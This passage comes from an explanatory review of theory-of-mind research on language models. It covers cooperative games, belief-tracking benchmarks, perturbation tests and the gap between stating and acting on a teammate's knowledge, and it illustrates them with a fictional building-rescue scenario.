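GPT-3.5 did little better than agents that chose at random, which scored 38 points. Agents trained by trial and error for 45 million steps needed 11.0 rounds, only slightly fewer than GPT-4 with the belief state. A central planner that saw everything and directed all three agents needed 6.0 rounds.

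The written belief state more than halved the time GPT-4 needed. It also cut the share of actions the game rejected from 28.2% to 13.9%, because agents less often tried to enter a room that wasn't adjacent or use a cutter they didn't have. Much of this gain probably comes from reminding the agents of what they had forgotten, and models that can take in more text would need the belief state less. Li and colleagues suggest extending it to cover what each teammate knows, and later systems do this.

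### Room 5 and Room 8

At one point in a game, Alpha walks into Room 5 and sees what is there. Charlie was in Room 5 earlier but has since moved to Room 6. When asked whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5 now, GPT-4 answers no, because Charlie has left and knows only what was there before. A model has to combine where Charlie is now with where Charlie has been to get this right, and GPT-3.5 leaves out where Charlie has been.

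The next question is whether Charlie is aware that Alpha knows what is in Room 5. GPT-4 with the belief state correctly answers yes, explaining that Alpha had sent a message saying it was on its way there to help with bomb 3. This reason is incomplete. From the message, Charlie could learn only what Alpha intended to do. Charlie can be confident that Alpha has seen the room because the game shows Charlie where Alpha is.

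In another case, Alpha announces that it is moving to Room 8, but the move fails because Alpha can't get there from where it is. When asked whether Charlie is aware that Alpha knows what is in Room 8, GPT-4 with the belief state replies that Charlie may assume Alpha will find out, since Alpha said it was going. The reply leaves out that Alpha never arrived and knows nothing about the room. Li and colleagues' annotators answered that Alpha doesn't know the contents, and that Charlie might think it does because of the message but should realise it doesn't, because Charlie can see that Alpha hasn't moved.

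In both cases the model relied on the announcement, which gave the right answer in Room 5 because Alpha actually arrived. In a damaged building, announced plans often fail. Suppose Mara radios that she is going to check the west stair, but rubble stops her halfway. A robot that reasons from the announcement will conclude that she knows the state of the stair and that Idris can count on her report. Li and colleagues found that such questions were hardest when an agent had passed on something false, usually by announcing an action that then failed.

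### Full marks with wrong beliefs

GPT-4 scored 90 points in every game, with or without the belief state. Its answers about what a teammate knew were wrong two in five times without the belief state and one in five times with it. The points reflected neither these errors nor the difference between the two teams.

The game makes this possible in several ways. Every message goes to everyone, so an agent that assumes its teammates know whatever anyone has announced will usually be right. Every agent can see where the others are. If an agent tries something impossible, the game explains the error and lets it try again, so most mistakes use up a turn but lose no points. The number of rounds does reflect some of the confusion, and in a rescue the difference between 12 rounds and 28 could decide whether someone gets out. But poor planning or a bad memory can also add rounds, and the count can't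 distinguish these from poor tracking of teammates. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of collaborating agents controlled by language models, makes the related point that an agent can coordinate well by reacting to what it sees its partner doing, and that researchers readily mistake this for a model of what the partner thinks.

Li and colleagues ran three games per condition, and many of the questions within a game concern the same few rooms and bombs, so the rise in accuracy from 64.3% to 69.4% at the third level could easily be chance. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4's 60% on teammates' knowledge is therefore a weak result, and GPT-3.5's 11.6% suggests that it systematically gave the wrong answer.

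Annotators judged the right answers by reading the complete record and considering whether the teammate was in the room, had been there before or had received a message about it. Li and colleagues call this an approximation because it assumes that each agent processes information as a rational person would. They suggest comparing an agent's answer with the teammate's own written belief state instead. That would work for a team of models, but Mara doesn't keep a written belief state.

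### Putting the pieces together

Newer models have much better memories and make fewer elementary mistakes, but they can still have trouble when no single agent has all the information. In July 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, published a test in which agents have to talk their way to one joint decision. There are 180 tasks in three groups of 60:

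- Two agents plan a menu. Each sees about half of the ingredients and one guest's scores for every dish.
- Two agents plan a menu from partial written descriptions of the guests, such as their allergies and tastes, in place of scores.
- Three agents divide up work, for instance in a cafeteria. Each knows its own time and abilities and sees part of the shared supplies, and one of them, the leader, makes the final decision.

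The agents talk for up to six rounds. Wang and colleagues score the decision as a percentage of the best possible result, and a plan that breaks a limit, such as by using more of an ingredient than there is, gets zero. They also ran the tasks with a single agent that had all the information. For the division of work, they added a full-information control, in which several agents still talk but each knows everything. The gap between this control and the normal run measures how much worse a team does when its information is spread out.

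The table gives average scores for four of the seven models, without outside tools.

| Model | Menu with scores: information split | Menu with scores: one agent knows all | Dividing work: information split | Dividing work: one agent knows all | Dividing work: all agents know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
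| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini plans a menu almost perfectly when it has all the facts, but fails almost completely when two copies of it each have half of them. Without the full-information run, the model would appear unable to plan a menu. On the division-of-work task, splitting the information lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 34 points and GPT-5.1's by 15. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by only 5, because it didn't do the task well even with all the facts.

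Switching from numbers to written descriptions lowered the strongest model's performance the most. GPT-5.1 scored 90.7 on those menus when one agent had all the information but 56.0 when two agents had to share it, and the pair reached no valid menu in four out of ten tasks. Radio traffic is much more like these descriptions than like a table of scores.

In one failure that Wang and colleagues examined, a team went wrong even though every agent reported honestly. The team shared 341 units of ingredients. Two workers could see 63 and 74 of them, the leader could see the other 204, and their instructions said they had to add the amounts together. A planning program proposed an allocation that the full supply would have covered, but the workers objected that it wasn't feasible because each treated the units it could see as the team's whole supply. The leader sided with them, and the team ended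 without a valid plan. Robots on Mara's floor and outside the building could make the same mistake with oxygen cylinders, each counting only those it could see and reporting a shortage.

Splitting the information among agents can also help. In a cafeteria task, a single agent with all the facts worked out that one worker would need seven units of time and had only six, then assigned the work to that worker anyway. When each agent was responsible for its own limits, the overloaded one refused the work. This probably explains why GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini divided work better as a team than alone.

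A team can score low even when it judges the situation well. In some runs, a planning program calculated the best plan from the agents' own estimates of what was available. With GPT-5.1, the program's last plan for dividing the work would have scored 96.7 on average, so those estimates must have been good. But the teams scored 76.1, and they never adopted the program's plan unchanged.

Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning to make the comparison fair, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and there was no human team for comparison. Most importantly, each agent in the menu tasks has to estimate what its partner can see, but the scores measure only the joint decision, not how often those estimates are right. Juneja and colleagues' household tasks measure both the outcome and what agents believe about their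 partners.

### The newest models as observers

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) again tests models as observers, this time with much newer models. The models read a complete history of events in which different people saw and heard different things. In one set of histories, agents move objects around a simulated house and send messages. In the other, five people arrange meetings, and some of them learn that a colleague's appointment can't be moved. Yin and colleagues ask the models in separate requests what happened, who received which information, and what each person now believes. Fixed rules determine the right answers, so neither human annotators nor a model has to judge them.

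The household results show where models have difficulty. The last column gives the model's accuracy on beliefs when it receives a list of the information each person obtained.

| Model | What happened | Who received what | What each person believes | Beliefs, given who received what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3% | 42.3% | 62.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% |
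| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

All four models follow the events almost perfectly, and Gemini is close to perfect throughout. Claude and Qwen lose track of which person learned which fact. They recover most of the lost accuracy when told who learned what, much as vision models did when Guo and colleagues gave them the list of blocks the director could see. On the calendar histories, Claude was right about every person's beliefs and GPT-6.1 Sol about 92.8% of them, so good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in another, and the models' ranking can reverse.

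Models with similar overall accuracy could also fail in different ways. Yin and colleagues separate cases in which a person has learned something new from cases in which they haven't and should keep their earlier belief. Claude was wrong in 35.7% of the cases without news and 7.6% of those with it. GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite pattern, with error rates of 4.4% and 15.9%. Mara has received no news in her case, so the right answer is that she still trusts the east stair. The published rates don't show what the models answered instead, so it isn't clear how often Claude assumed someone knew a fact they had never received. A rescue team would need to know that before using Claude as an observer, and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

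As in Li and colleagues' game, a correct decision was poor evidence that a model had correctly tracked what people believed. Yin and colleagues also asked where a particular person would go to fetch an object, which depends on where that person believes it is. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly at 183 of 218 points in the household histories, but at 70 of those 183, its separate account of what everyone believed contained at least one mistake. This choice may depend on a single belief, so mistakes about other beliefs need not affect it.

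These results come from 43 household scenarios, so the thousands of answers are far from independent. The rules that determine the right answers also assume that people take in whatever they see or hear and keep believing it until something changes their minds. Gemini's 99.4% therefore measures how well it follows those rules, which real people, like the players in Kolb and Feigh's kitchen, often break.

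## Do correct answers survive small changes in who can see what?

A model can answer a question about Mara correctly without working out what she knows. Mara doesn't know that the east stair has collapsed, but a model would also say so if it had only learned from its training text that the person asked about in this kind of story never knows. A perturbation test can expose this by changing one detail of the scenario, repeating the question and checking that the answer changes only when it should.

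| Change to the story | Does Mara know that the stair is down? | What would get this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | A model that assumes a broadcast reaches everyone |
| The drone is yellow instead of grey | No | A model that reacts to incidental wording |
| A notice reading "east stair closed" hangs behind a locked door on her floor | No | A model that treats whatever the story mentions as known |
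| Mara is looking at the stair through a window when it falls | Yes | A model that assumes the person in the story is uninformed |
| Mara radios "copy, east stair is out" | Yes | A model that goes only by the missing receipt |

Let g(s) be the right answer for scenario s and f(s) the model's answer. An irrelevant change r doesn't affect the right answer, so f(r(s)) should equal f(s). A relevant change v does, so f(v(s)) should equal the new right answer, g(v(s)). A model that always answers no gets the first three rows right and would look stable if tested only with irrelevant changes, but it fails on the last two rows.

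### A robot that asks how its actions look

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran tests of this kind for robots. In their setup, a robot has a plan and asks a language model how a person watching would interpret it. If the plan would confuse the person, the robot can choose another. They asked about four kinds of behaviour:

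- Explicable behaviour matches what the observer expects of a robot with that goal.
- Legible behaviour makes it easier to tell which of several goals the robot has.
- Predictable behaviour makes it easier to tell how the robot will reach a goal that the observer already knows.
- Obfuscatory behaviour leaves several goals open, so that the observer can't tell which one the robot has.

Verma and colleagues wrote one situation of each kind for five settings, 20 in all. The settings were a Fetch robot carrying blocks, a rover crossing a grid with blocked squares, the layout of such a grid, an urban search and rescue mission, and a port where a robot handles packages. In one rescue situation, a robot picks up a medical kit in a hallway. Paths lead to the patient's room from the left and the right, and the robot takes one step left. An observer above should find this predictable, because the robot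 is clearly taking the left-hand path.

One hundred people, 20 per setting, read the same descriptions, answered yes or no, and then chose a reason from a list. Their yes-or-no answers were right 69 to 74% of the time, depending on the setting. GPT-4 did much better than chance. People also tended to agree with its explanations, with average ratings of 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5 for the four kinds of behaviour.

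Results were much worse on three further tests. One of these, the uninformative-context test, adds a detail that shouldn't change the answer. In the Fetch version, the robot wears a label reading "Not a Legible Agent", but the observer can't read it. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour.

In the inconsistent-belief test, each prompt states that the observer can't see the robot acting. "Can't say" becomes an option and is the correct answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 situations right.

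The conviction test changes nothing. Verma and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same prompt ten times, and its answers kept switching between yes and no.

To see how people handle such changes, the researchers showed 20 more participants a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping towards one of two possible goals. With a clear view, 90% correctly judged the movement legible. When the robot wore a label in print too small to read, 85% still judged it legible, which was again correct. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% correctly chose "can't say" and the rest chose "no".

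GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, received frames from the same videos in four runs. The unreadable label didn't change its answers. With the blurred robot, GPT-4V answered in three of the four runs that it couldn't see the robot clearly, yet it still judged the movement legible. In the fourth run it got both questions wrong. The three runs are especially worrying for a rescue team because the model correctly reported the poor visibility but didn't take it into account when judging the movement.

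### How much the one-in-twenty result shows

The 75% and 1 in 20 figures can't be compared directly. The video study covered only one of the 20 situations, and with 20 participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The participants also had an easier task, because they could report their own uncertainty when looking at a blurred robot, whereas GPT-4 had to infer someone else's uncertainty while its prompt spelled out the plan.

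The wording also allows other answers. The prompt describes the plan, states that the observer can't see the robot, and asks whether the observer would find "such a partial plan" legible. A careful reader could take this as a question about the plan as described and answer yes, or reason that nobody can find a plan legible without seeing it and answer no. In the four situations about the layout of a grid, the observer has to judge the layout and doesn't need to see the robot move. But even excluding those four, GPT-4 was right at most once in 16.

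Some of the plain questions also have doubtful answers. Fetch has to tuck in its arms before it moves, and Verma and colleagues expected an observer who didn't know this to find the tucking inexplicable, but only 30% of participants did. In the rescue setting, 35% gave the expected answer about explicable behaviour, and the average across the five settings was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These questions are about how people would see the robot, so a model that disagreed with the answer key here might have been right.

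The conviction test used a setting that exaggerates inconsistency. A language model gives each possible answer a probability p and then picks one at random in line with those probabilities. A parameter called temperature, T, adjusts them first:

p_T(answer) ∝ p(answer)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest answer. The switching that Verma and colleagues describe comes from a temperature of 2, the maximum, though they also tried 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. At a temperature of 2, these become proportional to √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so the chance of "yes" falls to 75%. The chance of ten "yes" answers in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, compared with 35% at a temperature of 1. A model that was fairly sure of its answer would fail nearly every time at this setting,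 which no engineer would sensibly use for a rescue robot.

Both models date from 2023, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since, so we can't tell from these results how often a current model would fail. The results still show that a model can score well on plain prompts and fail almost completely on altered ones.

### Popcorn, chocolate and a cat

Verma and colleagues took the idea of the unreadable label from a dispute that began in February 2023. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models two types of false-belief task. In one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in the models as a by-product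 of learning language.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied with eight altered stories. Each change made the original story's correct answer wrong, but GPT-3.5, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's paper, still preferred that answer.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
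| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her there is popcorn inside | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The old place | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks round the room | The old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | The old place | 97% |
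| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The old place | 99% |

An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that, with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained a stray double space. With a single space, "popcorn" was the likelier answer.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply, even though it scores 99%. The argument applies to rescue work because damaged buildings produce combinations of events that tests don't cover.

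Kosinski later revised the tasks and added controls that make small changes to what a person sees or is told. Each of the 40 tasks now has a false-belief story and three versions in which the person isn't mistaken. In Sam's story, for example, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. Kosinski also wrote a reversed version of all four stories, swapping popcorn and chocolate in Sam's case. With two questions per story, a model has to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task.

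GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Solving a task required answering all 16 of its prompts correctly. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 90% of prompts would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks, and solving 75% would take about 98% accuracy per prompt.

The controls don't settle the dispute, partly because the order of events differs. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go by the label when the person read it at the end of the story. In Kosinski's example with the cousin, the cousin's call comes last, and GPT-4 answered correctly 99.6% of the time. When Sam looked inside and then read the label, it answered correctly 88.5% of the time. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that the last event has extra influence on the answer. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language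 models have a theory of mind?*, credit Kosinski with ruling out simple shortcuts but call for tests of other explanations, such as learned associations.

A recency effect would be easy to check in Mara's case. One transcript could end with her acknowledging the warning, and another with an old status report that lists the east stair as her exit. If she acknowledged the warning in both, the order shouldn't change the model's answer.

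### Why a transparent bag is hard

GPT-4 answered correctly when a bag was open but not when it was transparent. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why by adding one missing step of the reasoning at a time. They asked GPT-4 to complete each of 14 stories 20 times. In each story, someone is delighted to find a transparent container with a misleading label, so the model should infer that she likes what is really in it.

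| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4's original 20% is below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was systematically following the label. Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help. Stating that she recognised the contents helped most. The versions with "recognises what the label says" and "visualises" show that the gain doesn't come only from a longer story or from any mention of her mind.

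Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 wasn't simply matching patterns, but often failed to make common-sense inferences, such as that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. However, the last version almost states the belief, so the 90% result shows only that GPT-4 could use a fact about what someone had taken in when it didn't have to infer that fact. Yin and colleagues found the same gap in newer models, which were more accurate when given a list of who had learned what. If a rescue log records only "window faces east stair", a model may not infer that Mara saw the stair fall, so the log may need to record that directly.

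### When a failure isn't about beliefs

A model can give a wrong answer on an altered story for reasons other than poor tracking of beliefs. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that alterations often add other demands, such as reasoning about the physical properties of plastic or remembering a longer text. They also report that people do worse on altered stories, though models do worse still. They therefore recommend measuring human performance rather than assuming it is perfect.

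They separate two questions that the dispute tends to mix: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them in a similar way. Most of the positive evidence concerns the first question, while altered stories are meant to test the second. Both sides can be right if GPT-4 matches people on familiar stories by a method that fails on unfamiliar ones.

Describing something also makes it seem important. Someone in a room with a robot may never notice a small label on its head, but a sentence about the label in a prompt looks like a clue, because people usually mention things for a reason. Verma and colleagues' unreadable label therefore tests whether a model can resist a misleading hint as well as whether it tracks what the observer knows. A rescue robot needs to resist such hints, because many remarks in a radio log have nothing to do with Mara.

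Some stories are ambiguous about who has access to what. Ullman's version with the phone call still includes the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." A reader could take this to mean that John doesn't know about the cat, despite the call. Or suppose that Idris tells Mara about a gas leak by radio. Mara then goes off the air, and a new medic, Noor, joins the channel. Idris greets Noor as "Mara". Does he believe that the person he is talking to knows about the leak? A scorer who checks only who was on the channel would expect no, because Noor never heard the message. But Idris thinks he is talking to Mara, who did hear it, so yes is a better account of his belief. A model that answered yes would be marked wrong despite reasoning well. Asking it to explain its answer would help to identify such cases.

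Models can also lose points through caution. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 was at or above the human level on false beliefs but poor at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could draw the inference but was reluctant to commit to it. LLaMA2 beat the human participants on faux pas, but follow-up changes to the stories suggested that it did so because it tended to assume that people were ignorant, like the always-no model at the start of this section.

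Models can also pass for the wrong reasons. Once altered stories are public, developers can train a model to pass them without changing how it handles new ones, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" a test. Some researchers instead generate new stories in bulk. BigToM, a test that Hu and colleagues recommend, uses a language model to write stories from templates that link what a person perceives, wants and believes to what they do. This lets a tester add or remove a single observation. Ullman worried in 2023 that a generator would only give developers more material to train on.

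How strict a test should be depends on its purpose. Hu and colleagues want "pure" tests for scientific questions, but accept the strictest standard for systems that could cause emotional or physical harm. If a robot sends Mara to a missing stair, it matters little to her whether it misjudged her beliefs or misunderstood windows.

### The same problem in a different story

A perturbation can also replace the whole story while keeping its structure. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) used this method in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* to test whether GPT-4o has a working model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They looked for coherence (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstractness (it does so in the same way whatever the story is about) and consistency (its predictions of actions fit its explanations of them).

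In their first story, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives Jason's beliefs about the contents, the actual contents, and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. The 243 prompts cover every combination of nine possible sets of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents. Jason should walk to the basket only if he believes that the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes, whatever is really in it. GPT-4o's predictions agreed most closely with a rule-based model that used beliefs, desires and costs, which counts as evidence of coherence. But the task is lopsided, because "box" is the right prediction 85% of the time.

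The second story is about a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and they may be action films, romances or both. Every case matches one in the fruit story, with waiting in place of walking. If GPT-4o used the same reasoning for both stories, its answers to matching cases should be almost perfectly correlated.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two stories |
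|---|---|
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person wants | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and wants together | 0.39 |

Answers about beliefs stayed correct most often, which is mildly reassuring if a robot mainly needs to know what Mara believes. The weak result for desires would matter if the robot had to work out whether she was heading east because she thought the stair was safe or because she wanted to reach a casualty near it.

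Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions were consistent with its explanations. Suppose a model predicts that Mara will go east if she believes the stair is standing, and west if she believes it is down. If she then goes east, the model should infer that she believes the stair is standing. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. They also used a more lenient test, checking only whether GPT-4o would predict the action when given the belief or desire it had inferred. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both stories.

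Muchovej and colleagues go too far in concluding that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated, since the two could be related without producing a near-perfect score. They also compared GPT-4o with a rule-based model instead of with people, who might also treat an 85-minute wait differently from a 50-step walk. The paper appeared in 2026, but they ran the tests in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, which would work through intermediate steps before answering. Muchovej and colleagues expect similar results from other models but tested none.

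### Which failures remain in 2026

Newer models mostly avoid the simplest failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, was almost always right about beliefs in Yin and colleagues' household histories. Those histories came out in October 2026, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them. This result is therefore better evidence of progress than a high score on Ullman's stories, which have been public since 2023.

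Irrelevant changes can alter a model's answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with numbered blocks, asking a model what the director could see didn't change which block the director meant, but it made six GPT models, though not GPT-6 Astra, choose the wrong block more often.

Accuracy can also depend on the setting, as it did for GPT-4o in the film festival example. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on Yin and colleagues' calendar histories than on their household histories. The two sets differ in more than their subject, so this gap is weaker evidence that the setting matters than a gap produced by changing a single sentence would be.

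None of these newer tests repeats Verma and colleagues' change, in which one sentence removes the observer's view of the robot. A team choosing a model for rescue work would have to make that change when testing the model, using paired scenarios from the team's own missions.

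## Do models act on what they say their teammates know?

If someone asks the ground robot whether Mara knows about the stair, it may correctly answer no and then go back to delivering bandages without warning her. The robot has shown literal theory of mind, which is answering correctly about her belief, but not functional theory of mind, which is using that answer to decide what to do. It would still get a perfect score on most of the tests described so far.

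Someone who has just said that Mara is in danger will normally warn her, so we rarely worry about a gap between what people say and what they do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't assume the same of a language model, and that researchers need to measure separately whether a model can say what a teammate knows and whether it acts on it.

### A partner who always plays rock

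Riemer and colleagues had models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move, such as rock. Their literal measure is how often a model correctly predicts the partner's next move. This is a broader use of the term than Juneja and colleagues', which covers only reports of what others know or believe. Their functional measure is regret, the points a model loses by not playing the best response:

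Δ = Σ_t (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the model's score in round t and r*_t is the score of the best possible player. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best player chooses paper every time and earns 1 point per round. A player that chooses at random averages 0, so its average regret is 1 per round.

The last column below shows the regret each player would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions.

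| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLaMA-2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but scored about as badly as a random player. When Riemer and colleagues told a later model, LLaMA-3 70B, exactly what its partner was about to play, it still had a regret of 0.238 per round. Regret fell to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest score. The counting program had even lower regret, although it had to learn the game from scratch.

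By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played slightly better than the counting program while predicting its partner's moves much less accurately, so poor predictions don't prove that a model will act badly. But it played well only against some partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player is tempted to cheat a partner who cooperates, one partner responded to DeepSeek-R1's earlier moves. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 88.9% of that partner's moves, but its regret was still 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the counting program.

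These games have no hidden information, so they can't show whether a model would act on a teammate's false belief. A language model can also predict "rock" after fifty rocks just by continuing the pattern, without reasoning about its partner. The experiment does show that a model can correctly predict its partner's move and then not use that prediction when choosing its own.

### Mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, provide a simple test in which someone does lack information. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

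- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues call the second and third questions "applied" because the model has to account for Mary's ignorance without being asked about it. The table shows six of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
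|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

When a model gets the behaviour question wrong, it predicts what an informed person would do. GPT-5 did this in about a third of the stories. In Mara's case, a model making this mistake would predict that she will take the west stair, so a warning would seem unnecessary.

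In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because the toolbox contained a snake, without accounting for the fact that the neighbour couldn't know about it.

The awareness scores probably overstate how well models understand the stories. The person in every story is unaware, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size got 62.1%. This suggests that the smaller model's score comes more from a habit of answering "no" than from understanding the story. The judgement question is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy food is arguably a bad choice whatever the buyer knew. Gu and colleagues say that people answer the three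 questions more consistently than models do, so the wording can't explain all of the models' inconsistency.

They also put the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. These models could use the fact about Mary once it was in the prompt, but often failed to supply it themselves. However, asking a model first what someone can see may backfire, as it did with Guo and colleagues' numbered blocks.

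*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar effect in three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. An answered example from a similar story raised it to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that standard testing understates what models can do, but that an improved score doesn't prove the model had the knowledge all along. The second conclusion is sensible, because an example can simply teach a model to pick the option in which the person is uninformed.

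The size of the gap also depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on judgement, about twice the starting figure that Saxena and colleagues report for the same model. Saxena and colleagues counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, which may explain some of the difference.

### Private facts, closed rooms and few messages

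Juneja and colleagues' EnactToM requires models to act, whereas SimpleToM only has them answer questions. EnactToM's 300 tasks are set in simulated three-dimensional houses, and nearly all have two or three agents. Each agent can send a fixed number of messages and has at least one limit on where it can go, such as a room it can't enter. In 57% of the tasks, agents can also message only certain teammates. Some tasks add objects that behave unexpectedly, such as a switch that operates something in another room.

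Every agent gets a general description of the job, such as preparing a house for an inspection. The details are in private notes. One agent may learn which cabinet matters and another where an object is, but the notes never specify whom to inform or when. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals alongside the shared one.

The formal goal of a task combines physical conditions with conditions on knowledge. One example, in the notation used for Mara, is

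on(bowl, table) ∧ K_0(K_1(on(bowl, table))) ∧ open(cabinet)

In one task, the cabinet has to be open, the bowl has to be on the table, and agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows the bowl is there. Only the physical conditions count towards completing the task. After the run, the agents answer questions based on the knowledge conditions, such as what a teammate would report about the cabinet. Juneja and colleagues use task completion as the functional score and the agents' answers as the literal score.

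A language model writes the tasks, so each has to pass several checks:

1. A program confirms that the objects exist and that the K's are nested to the intended depth.
2. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions and messages that would achieve the whole goal. Every message uses up a token, so a plan can't exceed the limit.
3. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5, score the task on eight criteria. They reject it if, for example, one agent has nothing to do or the private notes give away a strategy.
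4. A team attempts the task with everyone's private notes visible to all. If the team fails even then, the problem lies in moving around or handling objects, so the task is dropped.

The last check is a full-information control. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even for a fully informed team. Juneja and colleagues also read 50 tasks and found that 49 had the stated depth, meaning that the agent who needed the information couldn't get it by going to look.

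### The picture frame on the wrong cabinet

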